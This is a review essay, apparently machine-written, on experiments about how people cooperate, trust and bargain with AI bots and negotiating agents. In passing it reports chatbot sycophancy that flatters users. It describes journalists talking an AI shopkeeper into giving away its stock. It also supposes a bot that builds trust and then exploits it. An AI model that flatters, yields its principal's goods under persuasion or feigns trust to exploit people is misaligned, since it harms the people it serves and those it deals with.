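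This result is compatible with the chatbot result. The robot made only one remark at the end of each round, which left people plenty of room to talk, whereas the chatbot took up more of the discussion than any student. The robot also admitted mistakes, which gave people something to respond to kindly. In a game where one person's error made everyone lose the round, hearing a teammate admit a mistake may have made it easier for the others to speak up.

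A helpful robot can still take over support that people would have given each other. *The Influence of Robot Verbal Support on Human Team Members* describes teams made up of two ingroup members, one outsider and a robot. When the robot encouraged the outsider, the outsider spoke more, but the ingroup members gave the outsider fewer signs that they were listening, such as "yeah" or "mm-hm".

### Norm leakage as a hypothesis

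If a few minutes with a machine can change how people treat each other, years of daily use might change them more. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Why sycophantic LLMs may imperil interactive norms between humans*, call this possibility norm leakage. They propose that it works in three steps:

1. A chatbot answers a curt command as readily as a polite request, so people learn that they can leave out courtesy and explanation.
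2. They repeat this style in many conversations until it becomes a habit.
3. The habit carries over to people, whom they treat more bluntly and judge more harshly.

Gu and colleagues think sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter and agree with their users, strengthens the process. A sycophantic chatbot doesn't object to a rude request or ask for an apology, as a friend might. They cite experiments in which a single conversation with such a chatbot made people less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict with another person.

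The evidence for the last step comes mainly from short experiments by Harrell and Traeger, Zhang and colleagues, and Tey and colleagues, none of which followed people beyond a single sitting. The experiments also don't all support the same mechanism. In Harrell and Traeger's experiment, people could only choose to cooperate or defect, so they couldn't practise being curt with the bots, yet the label still had an effect. That fits a general loss of empathy or trust better than a habit of giving orders.

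"Norm" is also a strong word for what these studies measured. A person who is brusque out of habit may still know that others disapprove, and if so, the norm, in Bicchieri's sense, has not changed.

Habits formed with machines may not carry over to people at all. People behave differently with colleagues, children and pets, and usually keep those habits separate. *Can chatbots teach us how to behave?* leaves open how rudeness to AI assistants affects real life. The effect may depend largely on whether people see an assistant as more like a person or a broken-down car. Gu and colleagues themselves expect more carry-over when the two situations seem alike, and accept that some people may practise patience rather than bluntness with a chatbot.

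It is unclear whether making machines more humanlike would help. Harrell and Traeger suggest that people might feel more empathy for a humanlike bot and so treat the next person less coldly. But Gu and colleagues cite experiments by Kim and McGill in which machines with apparent social and emotional skills led participants to see real people as more machinelike, and so to become more tolerant of mistreating them.

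Very little of the evidence covers more than one day. Gu and colleagues point to a four-week study in which people who used a chatbot more reported socialising less with other people. The study had no group without a chatbot, and people who were already withdrawing from others may have used it more.

*Out of sync* (Nixon, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a later study from the laboratory that ran the stranded-climber study, provides the closest thing to long-term evidence from teams. Forty-eight students in 17 teams worked with the same AI teammate in weekly chats of about ten minutes over five weeks. In nine teams, the AI questioned ideas when the group agreed too quickly. In the other eight, it invited quiet members to contribute and pointed out when the group had overlooked someone's contribution.

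Students rated the encouraging AI as less helpful in every session the researchers analysed, and some called it a "yes-man" or an "annoying cheerleader". But they gradually became more positive about how their team worked together. Teams with the encouraging AI rated their collaboration lower than teams with the questioning AI at first, but higher by the end (p = 0.015). An experiment that stopped after one session would have concluded that the questioning AI was better for the team.

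Students may have learned from the AI to include each other, or they may have bonded over how irritating it was. Teams that rated the AI as less helpful improved more, which gives some support to the second explanation. Every team had an AI, so the study can't show whether students would have come to work together just as well without one. The researchers also changed the AI's instructions after the first session and left two of the six sessions out of their main analysis, one because of a technical fault. They measured only how students felt about their own team, not how they treated anyone outside it.

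Gu and colleagues suggest giving some people a chatbot that obeys every command and others a chatbot that stays polite but sets limits, then tracking how they treat other people. To measure norm spillover, the experiment would also need a group that uses no chatbot and a game with a human stranger weeks later, when people have had time to return to their usual behaviour.

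## Choosing between human and AI partners

In most experiments so far, researchers decided who played with whom. Even in the 2020 network study, where bots suggested which ties to make or break, nobody could replace a bot with a person. When people can choose, a generous bot might win partners away from humans, who might then have to become more generous to compete.

*Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners* (Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) reports three studies of how people choose between human and AI partners, with 975 participants in total. Each group had five investors and ten candidates who competed for the investors' points. In hybrid groups, five candidates were bots that used OpenAI's GPT-4o. The bots were given the rules and made-up personalities, but no instructions about how generous to be.

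### One round of the game

1. An investor receives 10 points and meets two candidates.
2. The investor sends them a question, and each candidate replies. Both candidates see both replies.
3. The investor keeps the 10 points or gives them all to one candidate, in which case they triple to 30.
4. Without knowing the investor's choice, each candidate decides how many of the 30 points to return if chosen.
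5. All three players see what the investor chose and what both candidates decided.

Investors gained points if the chosen candidate returned more than 10. The same three players never met twice, and investors saw no record of a candidate's past behaviour. They could therefore learn how candidates generally behaved, but not which individuals to trust.

### Hidden bots got little credit

In the first study, nobody told the players about the bots, and investors showed no preference for them even though they returned more. Bots returned 19.1 points on average, compared with 11.4 for the human candidates in the same groups, so investors nearly doubled their money with a bot but did little better than break even with a human.

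The investors could have spotted the bots by the length of their messages. Replies were supposed to be no longer than one sentence, but the bots' replies averaged 120 characters and the humans' averaged 48. An investor who always chose the longer reply would have earned more than the real investors did.

Before revealing the decisions, the researchers asked investors what they expected each candidate to return.

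| Candidate | Actual return | Expected return | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 11.4 | 12.8 | +1.4 |
| Bot | 19.1 | 13.7 | −5.4 |

Jiang and colleagues call this misattribution. Investors credited humans with some of the bots' generosity and blamed bots for some of the humans' selfishness. The best evidence is how expectations changed over time. Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues' conference paper on the first two studies, *Miscalibrated trust hinders effective partner choices in human-AI collectives*, describes this change in more detail. Between the first round and the last, the return investors expected from human candidates rose from 11.8 points to 13.7, while the actual return fell from 12.9 to 9.7. By the end, the average investment in a human lost money.

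Misattribution can't be the whole explanation. An investor who couldn't tell humans from bots but had learned the overall average would have expected about 15.2 points from everyone, overestimating humans and underestimating bots by 3.9 points each. The investors' actual expectations averaged only 13.2, so they were also too pessimistic about candidates in general. They probably started by expecting about 12 points, which is realistic for humans, and adjusted too slowly.

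At the end, 83% of players in hybrid groups thought their group contained at least one bot, but so did 55% in the human-only groups. Despite their mistakes, investors in hybrid groups earned more than those in human-only groups, because the bots returned so much.

### Disclosure hurt the bots at first and helped them later

In the second study, 300 people played ten rounds. The researchers told everyone that some candidates could be bots, and in half of the groups an icon showed which ones. The table shows what investors did in those groups.

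| Rounds | Chose a bot | Chose a human | Kept the points |
|---|---|---|---|
| First two | 36% | 53% | 11% |
| Last five | 54% | 39% | 7% |

Both gaps between bots and humans are only just significant (p = 0.038 and 0.045), but the reversal is more convincing because it also appeared in the third study.

These percentages also understate investors' preferences, because they include rounds in which both candidates were bots or both were human. If the pairing was fully random, only about 56% of rounds offered a choice between a bot and a human. In those rounds, roughly two thirds of the investors who invested must have chosen the human at first, and almost two thirds must have chosen the bot later.

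In the first two rounds, investors were reluctant to choose bots even though they expected at least as many points back from them as from humans (13.7 versus 12.1), so distrust doesn't seem to explain their reluctance. They may have preferred to let a person have the money, since the chosen candidate keeps whatever they don't return. The studies can't test this because they didn't vary who received the bots' points.

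By the last round, investors expected 18.2 points from bots and 13.4 from humans. Disclosure also helped them choose better. They fell short of the best available choice by 2.7 points per round when they knew who was a bot and by 3.9 when they didn't.

This result is more encouraging than the one from Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues' two-person games, where disclosure reduced cooperation for most of the game. One reason may be that investors saw what both candidates would have returned, so even those who always chose humans kept learning how generous the bots were. Outside the laboratory, people who avoid AI partners don't get this feedback and may never learn that they were wrong about them.

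Investors also had reason to learn how the bots behaved. *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026) studied a game in which players could not infer anything about a partner's behaviour from an AI label. The 2,234 participants played in groups of three, dividing 12 points. Any two players could agree on a division and leave the third with nothing. Every player was a person, but the others saw some of them labelled as AI, and nobody knew their own label.

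In groups with both labels, players labelled as AI earned about 18% less than those labelled as human, and the gap did not clearly change over ten rounds. Most of the gap came from players labelled as AI receiving less when they were included in agreements, though they were also left out slightly more often. Players labelled as human who faced one opponent of each kind offered 3.3 points to the "human" and 2.4 to the "AI" in their first proposal of a round. The two games differ in many ways, but together they suggest that experience reduces the penalty when an AI partner is clearly better than a human one, and may not when the two are equally good.

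### What changed in a longer game

The third study had another 300 people and 18 rounds. With disclosure, investors again favoured humans at first and bots later, and the share choosing a human settled at around 40%. Human candidates earned significantly less in the second half than in the first.

When identities were hidden, investors also eventually chose bots more often than humans, by 50% to 41% in the second half. But as they chose humans less, they mostly kept their points instead, whereas investors who could see the labels switched to bots. The investors who predicted returns least accurately kept their points most often.

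Jiang and colleagues suggest that hidden bots could eventually make people unwilling to invest at all. But the change they found was small, and investors still kept their points only about 9% of the time. The third study had no human-only groups, so it can't show whether investors would have become just as cautious without bots.

### Did people copy the bots' generosity?

Human candidates don't seem to have imitated the bots, even though they saw what a competing bot wrote and how much it would have returned. In the first study, they returned 11.4 points in hybrid groups and 12.3 in human-only groups. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 2.6 points less to 0.7 more in hybrid groups, which rules out more than a small increase.

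That study tested competition only weakly, though, because investors chose human candidates about as often in hybrid groups as in human-only ones. Human candidates had more reason to worry in the second study, where they eventually lost partners because of disclosure. They returned 12.2 points with disclosure and 11.0 without it. The difference was not significant, but the interval runs from 0.6 points less to 3.0 more, so competition may have made people moderately more generous.

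Jiang and colleagues also report that when identities were known, human candidates returned less in later rounds, which kept up their earnings although investors chose them less often. This was a fall over time within the disclosed groups, not lower returns than in the groups with hidden bots. Returns also fell in the human-only groups of the first study. As with the usual decline in public goods games, the fall alone is not evidence that generous bots made people more selfish.

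### Why no one person could improve the humans' reputation

Human candidates had little to gain from competing on generosity, because investors saw a candidate's return only after choosing and couldn't recognise that candidate in later rounds. At best, a generous person improved investors' opinion of human candidates in general.

Suppose investors choose a candidate in 39% of rounds and the candidate returns 12 of the 30 points, keeping 18. The candidate then earns an average of about 7 points per round. A candidate who returns 17 points keeps only 13, and investors would have to choose that candidate in 54% of rounds for earnings to stay the same. But when one of five human candidates returns 5 more points, the average for humans rises by only 1 point, and the other four benefit as much as the generous one. The humans' reputation is therefore a public good, and each candidate does best by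 free riding on it.

The human candidates might have gained nothing even if they had acted together. If all five had returned 17 points, they would have needed to attract as many investments as the bots did in the later rounds just to earn as much as they had before.

The bots also look less successful when measured by points earned. With 54% of choices and an average return of 19.2, a bot would earn about 5.8 points per round, while a human candidate with 39% of choices and an average return of 12.2 would earn about 6.9. The bots attracted more partners by keeping fewer points, which they could do easily because software has no use for points.

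Across the 15 groups with disclosure in the second study, investors chose human candidates more often in groups where humans returned more (correlation 0.62). With so few groups, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.16 to 0.86. The finding fits the idea that a better group reputation attracts investors, but investors may also have been reacting to other differences between the groups, such as more persuasive messages.

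If investors could see each candidate's record, a person who returned 17 points would be the only candidate to benefit from it. Human candidates would then have a reason to compete with each other as well as with the bots, and would probably return more. They might still lose partners to the bots, which would also have excellent records. The bots varied little in how much they returned and kept their promises, while people tended to return less than they promised. Jiang and colleagues didn't test individual reputations, but suggest that letting candidates discuss their behaviour as a group might help them build a shared reputation.

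People who have no record of an AI's past behavior could also judge it by the aims its owner has given it. Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, set up markets in which experts competed for customers who couldn't tell whether they needed a cheap or an expensive treatment. Experts could let a language model make their decisions and, in some versions, choose its aims. When customers could see these aims, experts whose models took other people's interests into account attracted far more customers than human experts or experts with self-interested models. The markets lasted a single round, so customers didn't need experience to find the better partners. When the aims were hidden, the gains in efficiency disappeared.

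### What a good reputation earns a bot

People often help those who have helped others, which gives everyone a reason to be helpful. In *Reputation-based reciprocity in human–bot and human–human networks* (2025), Harrell and Traeger studied whether individual reputations still encourage people to help when some of the players are bots.

In the first experiment, 2,192 people played in circles of two humans and two bots. In each round, a player could give up to ten tokens to the next player, after seeing what that player had just given to someone else. Each token doubled in value when given. The bots gave as many tokens as they saw their recipient give. Half the participants knew which players were bots, and the rest thought everyone was human.

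People who knew which players were bots gave about half a token less per round. The drop came from people who were giving to a bot. Knowing that a bot would decide how much they received made no clear difference. In both versions, people also gave 0.38 tokens more for each token their recipient had given. Giving less to a bot could therefore reduce giving between other players, because anyone who did so looked less generous to the next giver.

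In the second experiment, 1,985 people made single decisions about whether to give away one token, and the labels were truthful. For some decisions, they first learned whether the possible recipient had helped someone else. The table shows how often they gave.

| Possible recipient | Had helped | Had not helped |
|---|---|---|
| A person who could help a person | 68% | 16% |
| A person who could help a bot | 63% | 22% |
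| A bot that could help a person | 43% | 12% |
| A bot that could help a bot | 43% | 11% |

A good reputation earns a bot help, but less than it earns a person. Humans who had helped a person were 52 percentage points more likely to receive the token, while bots that had done so were 31 points more likely. People also got less credit for helping a bot, which raised their chances by 41 points, and others punished them less for refusing to help one. In a mixed group, the incentive to help is therefore about a fifth weaker when a bot needs the help.

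People use reputation for different purposes in the two sets of experiments, which helps reconcile the results. An investor uses it to predict how much money a partner will return, so a generous bot is worth choosing however the investor feels about machines. In Harrell and Traeger's game, the giver gets nothing back from the recipient, so a good reputation matters mainly if it makes the recipient seem to deserve help. People may therefore often choose generous bots as investment partners but give them little help when the bots will return nothing.

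The researchers again didn't say what would happen to a bot's earnings, and participants couldn't choose their recipients. Harrell and Traeger point out that in a network where people can change their ties, humans might build their reputations by helping only each other and exclude the bots.

### Bots that learn, and newer models

Jiang and colleagues deliberately gave their bots no information about other rounds or about competing candidates' messages, so the bots could not adapt. A bot that learned to maximise its own points would probably return less than 19, since investors would have little reason to leave a bot that still returned clearly more than the humans. It might also stay generous until it had built trust and then exploit that trust. The finding that people come to prefer bots therefore depends on the bots staying generous.

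The result probably doesn't depend on GPT-4o in particular. Jiang and colleagues later gave the same instructions to several other language models. All of them wrote longer messages than people did, and all but one small model returned more points. But nobody played against these models, and the experiment with GPT-5.2 in *Playing Against the Machine* assigned people their partners rather than letting them choose.

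In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people whether they would rather discuss a recent emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger. They then randomly assigned 944 people to a five-minute chat with one or the other, regardless of their choice. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in the next.

Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to an AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. Shi and colleagues conclude that people come to prefer whichever kind of partner they have just had. But the group sizes in their analysis show that preferences changed mainly among those who talked to a person. About 68% of the people assigned to an AI had wanted one beforehand, so that share hardly changed. Among those assigned to a person, the share preferring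 an AI fell from about 62% to 45.5%. People had found the human listeners less judgmental than they expected.

Longer use may have a different effect. In a 28-day study of 981 people, Shi and colleagues found that daily conversations with ChatGPT shifted preferences from humans towards AI, but only when the conversations were personal.

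## AI that decides or bargains on a person's behalf

Most of the bots in the experiments so far did not represent anyone. A negotiating agent acts for a principal, a person or company that keeps what the agent wins and pays for its mistakes, so anyone who takes advantage of the agent takes money from the principal. Since people share more with a machine when a human receives its earnings, they might treat a negotiating agent much as they would treat its principal.

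In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) had 2,905 people in the United Kingdom play five games in pairs. ChatGPT could decide in place of one player in each pair, but that player still received the money. In some versions a random draw determined whether ChatGPT took over, and in others the player chose whether to delegate. The partner made one decision for facing the person and another for facing ChatGPT, except in the versions that the researchers call opaque, where the partner made a single decision without knowing which of the two they faced.

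The games included the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. In the trust game, the first player could send 2 units, which tripled to 6, and the second player could return any part of them. In the coordination game, both players picked one of five planets and earned more if they picked the same one. In the ultimatum game, one player proposed how to divide 10 units and the other set the lowest offer they would accept. If the offer was lower than that, both got nothing.

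### A small drop in every game

The last column of the table divides each gap by the typical spread of people's answers. Researchers usually call a value of 0.2 small.

| Decision | Person decides | ChatGPT decides for the person | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted the other player | 74% | 62% | 0.26 |
| Units returned to a player who trusted them (of 6) | 2.55 | 2.35 | 0.14 |
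| Cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma | 56% | 49% | 0.14 |
| Cooperated in the Stag Hunt | 76% | 70% | 0.14 |
| Picked the most popular planet | 69% | 60% | 0.19 |
| Units offered in the ultimatum game (of 10) | 4.81 | 4.53 | 0.20 |
| Lowest offer they would accept (of 10) | 4.12 | 4.17 | 0.03 |

Greed can't explain the drop in cooperation in the Stag Hunt, because defecting against a cooperative partner earned 5 units instead of 8. Karpus and colleagues had found the same six-point gap in 2021, but their sample was too small for the gap to be statistically significant. Dvorak's participants also rated the AI as less trustworthy and less cooperative than people, and said they cared less about equality when the AI decided for someone. So both distrust and weaker concern for the other player seem to have contributed to the drop.

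Trust fell the most, whereas the Americans in Karpus and colleagues' trust game had trusted an AI about as much as a person. Dvorak's participants may have treated the person and ChatGPT differently partly because they made their decisions about them side by side.

Participants' distrust of ChatGPT was only partly justified. It always cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma and the Stag Hunt, so people who defected against it in the Stag Hunt earned 3 units less than they would have by cooperating. But it returned little in the trust game and rarely picked the most popular planet. Participants got no feedback between games, so they couldn't learn how it played.

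### Who gained when ChatGPT decided

In the prisoner's dilemma, ChatGPT's cooperation lowered the earnings of the person it played for. Each player earned 5 units if both cooperated and 3 if both defected. If only one defected, that player earned 8 and the other earned 1. The cooperation rates in the table would give the following average earnings.

| Who decides for the principal | Principal earns | Partner earns |
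|---|---|---|
| The principal, cooperating 56% of the time | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| ChatGPT, and the partner knows | 3.0 | 6.5 |
| ChatGPT, and the partner still cooperates 56% of the time | 3.2 | 6.3 |

A person who openly delegates to ChatGPT loses about 1.4 units. Only a fifth of that loss comes from the partner's reaction to ChatGPT. The rest occurs because ChatGPT always cooperates, even though the people it plays with often defect.

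Even so, people delegated 38% of their decisions when the partner would know about it and 41% when the partner wouldn't. They delegated least in the Stag Hunt (24% and 28%) and most when deciding whether to trust someone (51% and 55%). These rates may overstate people's enthusiasm, because people who delegated a decision didn't have to write a justification for it.

Partners did not treat players better when those players could choose ChatGPT's values. The players answered seven questions, such as whether they preferred fairness or efficiency, and ChatGPT made decisions for them based on their answers. Partners knew this but reacted in much the same way as they did to AI that wasn't personalised, and they didn't think the personalised AI represented the other person adequately.

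### When people don't know whether AI is involved

People in the opaque versions treated the unknown partner as they would a person. Dvorak and colleagues combined all the decisions into an index of how much those decisions raised players' payoffs. The index averaged 0.69 when the partner was a person, 0.65 when it was ChatGPT and 0.71 when it was unknown.

People knew that others might be delegating, and on average thought it fairly likely. If they had averaged how they treat people and how they treat ChatGPT, the index should have fallen by about 0.016, but the 95% interval for the difference rules out a fall of more than about 0.005. They therefore seem to have treated the unknown partner more like a person than like ChatGPT. However, they made only one decision where others made two, which may explain part of the result.

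In another experiment, people cooperated less when they knew that others in their group might be using AI. Atella-Suri and Kube (2026) recruited 241 people through the University of Bonn for *Cooperation and Coordination When Others May Use AI*. The main comparison covers the 161 who were not allowed to use AI. Half learned that nobody in their group was allowed to use it, and the other half that some group members might be using it. Humans made every final decision.

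Participants first played a public goods game once, in groups of four, with 20 tokens each. They then played a weakest-link game, in which each player divided 20 hours between themselves and a joint project. Each hour kept earned that player one coin, and the project paid every player 1.6 coins for each hour put in by the member who contributed least. If all four put in 20 hours, each earned 32 coins. If three put in 20 hours and the fourth put in none, the fourth earned 20 coins and the others earned nothing.

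An extra hour costs one coin and pays 1.6 coins only if everyone else also puts in that hour, so it is worth working only if the chance of that is above 62.5%. If the three other players decide independently, each must be about 86% likely to put in the hour, so even slight doubt about the others can make less effort the better choice.

| Average in tokens or hours | Public goods, nobody may use AI | Public goods, others may | Weakest link, nobody may use AI | Weakest link, others may |
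|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own contribution or effort | 9.53 | 7.39 | 12.62 | 10.40 |
| Expected from the others | 7.79 | 7.28 | 11.38 | 9.41 |
| Own view of what is appropriate | 7.26 | 6.47 | 10.98 | 8.85 |
| What they thought others find appropriate | 8.64 | 6.61 | 10.05 | 9.03 |

Contributions fell by 22% and effort by 18%. The paper gives 29% and 21% because it expresses each gap as a percentage of the lower average. The researchers had predicted that effort would rise, since AI advice might help people see that everyone gains from working hard. Both falls are uncertain, with 95% intervals from roughly zero to 4.4 tokens for contributions and 4.4 hours for effort.

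The share of conditional cooperators was about the same when nobody could use AI (73%) as when others might be using it (80%). But the conditional cooperators who thought others might be using AI matched the others' contributions less closely.

In the public goods game, people gave 2.1 fewer tokens although they expected only 0.5 fewer from the others, a drop that was not significant. Their estimate of what others consider appropriate, which Bicchieri calls a normative expectation, clearly fell. In the weakest-link game, the significant drops were in the effort people expected and the effort they themselves thought appropriate.

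People had reason to fear selfish advice from one model, ChatGPT 5.3 Instant. When the researchers asked each model for advice on the public goods game 100 times, ChatGPT recommended giving nothing 95 times. Gemini 3 Fast recommended giving nothing 43 times and giving everything 54 times. In the weakest-link game, ChatGPT recommended no effort 81 times, while Gemini recommended full effort 95 times.

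It isn't clear why uncertainty reduced cooperation in Bonn but not in Dvorak and colleagues' experiment. Fairness may be part of the reason, since the Bonn participants faced a ban that didn't apply to everyone, whereas each of Dvorak's participants had a turn with ChatGPT's support. People may give less when others face looser rules, whether or not those rules concern AI. Researchers could test this by replacing AI with another aid, such as a calculator, that only some members could use. Atella-Suri and Kube also cite an experiment by Shen and colleagues in which AI assistance for one player did not significantly change overall cooperation, although players without it saw the assisted players as more competitive and less warm.

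### How bargaining differs from the cooperation games

Suppose a seller would accept any price above $40 for a bicycle and a buyer would pay up to $70. Any price in between leaves both better off, and the $30 difference is the surplus they divide. Each extra dollar one of them gets comes out of the other's share, but if either refuses to trade, they lose the whole surplus.

Bargainers can punish each other by walking away, an option the basic public goods game lacks. A buyer who thinks a price is unfair can refuse it, though both sides then lose out. The threat to walk away works only if the other side believes it, so a seller's agent that accepts every offer lets buyers get the bicycle for $41. The agent loses nothing, but the seller loses up to $29.

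Talking also matters more in bargaining, because each side knows things the other doesn't. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (Yang and Nyarko, 2026) gives the example of a buyer who urgently needs a web domain for a product launch. If she mentions the deadline, the seller can hold out for more money. If she hides it, the two may never discover that they both want a quick sale. The paper cites a review of 32 negotiation studies, which found that in about one in five deals, the two sides failed to agree on an issue even though they wanted the same outcome.

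### Offers and rejections in Osaka

In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026) ran a laboratory experiment at the University of Osaka in which people bargained without talking. In each of ten rounds, the 78 participants bargained with a new partner over how to divide 100 points. A third of the participants bargained with other people and the rest with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and they knew which kind of partner they had.

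The first player made an offer. The second player could accept it or make a counteroffer, which the first player could accept or answer with a final offer. Each delay reduced the first player's points to 60% of their value and the second player's to 40%. If they never agreed, both got nothing.

If both players care only about money, the first player should offer 16 points, but hardly anyone offered so little. In the last stage the first player could claim everything, which is worth 60 points one stage earlier. The second player would therefore have to offer 60 in the middle stage and keep 40, and those 40 points are worth only 16 at the start.

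In one of the AI groups, the AI's points could benefit a person, because each participant had a 50% chance of being paid from the earnings of an AI that had bargained with someone else. The table shows how people behaved in the three groups.

| | With a person | With an AI | With an AI whose points had a beneficiary |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's average opening offer | 41.7 | 38.2 | 38.3 |
| Equal splits among 130 opening offers | 27 | 9 | 11 |
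| People's acceptance of opening offers below 50 | 85.3% | 86.0% | 97.6% |
| Rounds that ended without agreement | 8.5% | 1.9% | 0% |
| Average earnings of people who moved first | 51.4 | 56.3 | 55.7 |
| Average earnings of people who moved second | 38.0 | 36.7 | 40.2 |

People offered the AI about 3.5 points less than they offered a person, but accepted unequal offers from each about equally often. These acceptance rates are based on different sets of offers, because people's offers varied while the AI offered exactly 40 in almost every round.

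The AI usually opened by offering the second player 40 points. A second player who rejects that offer can't come out ahead, because even all 100 points are worth only 40 to them in the next stage, and they earn less if they ask for anything short of all 100. Fu and colleagues report that in all 18 cases where someone rejected the AI's opening offer, that person's counteroffer would have earned them less than accepting. The same was true in 11 of the 15 cases where someone rejected a person's opening offer. The difference may therefore reflect the size of the AI's offers rather than a greater willingness to give up points to punish the AI.

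After an opening offer was rejected, pairs of people reached an agreement in only 4 of 15 cases, while pairs with an AI did so in 33 of 38. One reason is that when the AI rejected an offer, it made a generous counteroffer, which gave the other player 58 or 59 points on average.

Linking the AI's points to a human payment made people more likely to accept its unequal offers but did not clearly raise their own offers to it. Fu and colleagues suggest that responders did not want to cost another participant money. Participants read only that their own payment might depend on an AI's earnings, and had to work out that the AI's points might go to someone else. Anyone who misread this might have accepted a low offer to protect their own payment. Most participants understood the rule, but many said it had little influence on them.

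Each group had only 26 people, and the main test of acceptance rates treats every response as independent even though each person responded about five times. A few stubborn people could therefore account for most of the 18 rejections in the ordinary AI group. The experiment also had no group that bargained with an AI without being told it was one, so it can't separate the effect of knowing that the partner was an AI from the effect of how the AI bargained.

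### What other bargaining experiments found

Other experiments had mixed results. Fu and colleagues describe one by Erlei and colleagues in which many people preferred a human opponent to an AI even when this cost them money. In another, by Ozkes and colleagues, people made little distinction between humans and algorithms in a one-shot ultimatum game. Borthakur and colleagues found that people playing a repeated version rejected unfavourable offers from an AI more often than similar offers from humans, unlike people in the Osaka experiment.

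An AI can also gain an advantage over the people it bargains with. In an experiment on supply contracts by Chen and Huang, which Fu and colleagues also review, people playing retailers bargained with language models playing suppliers. The results were mostly similar to those of bargaining between humans. But when the retailers bore the risk of unsold stock and the two sides could exchange only formal offers, the models got higher prices.

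Language models generally seem to be cautious bargainers. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) reports that they accepted most offers in a trading game, while people made concessions partly out of fairness. According to a summary in *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026), groups of people and groups of models created about the same total surplus. The models made modest proposals that others usually accepted, while people asked for more and were rejected more often. Groups can therefore create the same total surplus while bargaining very differently, and an agent that settles readily may be giving away the share of the person it represents.

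People can exploit this readiness to please. *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes how journalists at *The Wall Street Journal* talked an AI shopkeeper into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and the rest of its stock. The journalists were not a random sample of customers, but the case shows how much more an agent can lose in open conversation than in a game where it can give away only a fixed number of points.

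### Markets where agents haggle for people

Companies already use bargaining agents. Fu and colleagues list Walmart, whose chatbots negotiate with suppliers; the clothing retailer ASOS, whose bot haggles with customers; and the Chinese second-hand market Xianyu. None of these examples includes a controlled comparison of how people treat the agents with how they treat human negotiators.

The most detailed trial is Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), in which 69 of the company's employees let its Claude models buy and sell their belongings. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell or buy and at what price. The agents then negotiated with each other for a week, without consulting anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. The employees met afterwards to exchange the goods.

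Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, everyone's agent was Claude Opus 4.5, its strongest model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. Participants didn't know that the models differed. Only one run, in which everyone had Opus, led to real exchanges, so nobody lost money by having a weaker agent.

People represented by Opus made about two more deals each than people represented by Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Each difference was 12–13% of the average price, which was about $20. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Instructions to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices set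 by people who gave those instructions.

Participants didn't seem to notice unequal deals. On a scale from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), they rated deals by Opus agents 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the results they got with Opus and 11 preferred those they got with Haiku.

The survey was too small to show that people can't tell the difference. With 28 people, a preference for the Opus results would have been statistically significant only if at least 20 shared it. But participants saw the results of all four runs, which gave them a better chance of spotting a bad price than people in an ordinary market, who see only their own deals. The participants were colleagues who had volunteered. 46% said they would pay for such a service.

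Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a sequel with books, tested how well the agents understood the people they represented. After a five-minute chat, an agent's ranking of ten books agreed with its person's ranking on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Anthropic concluded that the market fell short mainly because the agents knew too little about people's tastes, and that the choice of model again mattered more than the instructions.

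These trials don't show how people treat an AI that bargains with them, because agents acted for both sides. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) has the same limitation, since AI agents represented both customers and businesses in its simulated market.

People may not want to hand over control to an agent, even when it does better. Yang and Nyarko describe an experiment by Zhu and colleagues with more than 200 participants. People preferred an AI adviser that left the decisions to them, but they got better results when an AI negotiated for them.

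### An AI that works for both sides

An AI can also help two people bargain without representing either of them. Yang and Nyarko had 344 Americans negotiate the sale of a web domain in pairs. For half the pairs, the first deal they reached was final. For the other half, GPT-4.1 then interviewed each person in confidence and proposed a new deal, which replaced the first only if both accepted.

Pairs adopted the new deal 87% of the time. People who had the AI's help rated their satisfaction with the final agreement 0.74 points higher on a 7-point scale (95% interval 0.38 to 1.11) and thought it was fairer. The AI rarely changed the price and mostly added other terms that the pairs' own deals almost never included.

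The timing probably helped, because once the price is settled, a buyer can admit that she has a deadline without giving the seller a reason to charge more. If she dislikes the new proposal, she still has the original deal. Earlier software for improving deals after they were made had much less success. Of 163 pairs in one study whose agreements left room for improvement, only 21 reached a better deal, partly because they had to reopen the negotiation themselves.

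The pairs without the AI had no interview or second proposal, so the study doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the AI's skill. A human mediator or just being asked what else they wanted might also have made people more satisfied. The study does show that people will often accept an AI's suggestion when they can refuse it without penalty and the AI isn't trying to win money from them.

### Later bargaining between people

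No one appears to have measured whether bargaining with an AI changes how people later bargain with other humans. In the Osaka experiment, each participant kept the same kind of partner for all ten rounds. In *Project Deal*, people met only to hand over goods at prices their agents had already agreed on.

The Osaka results give some reason to test whether bargaining with an AI changes how people later bargain with each other. Over the ten rounds, people who bargained with an AI became more willing to accept unequal offers, until nearly all accepted them, while people who bargained with humans changed only modestly. Someone used to accepting 40 points from an AI might also accept 40 from a person, or might still reject it because an unfair offer from a person feels like an insult.

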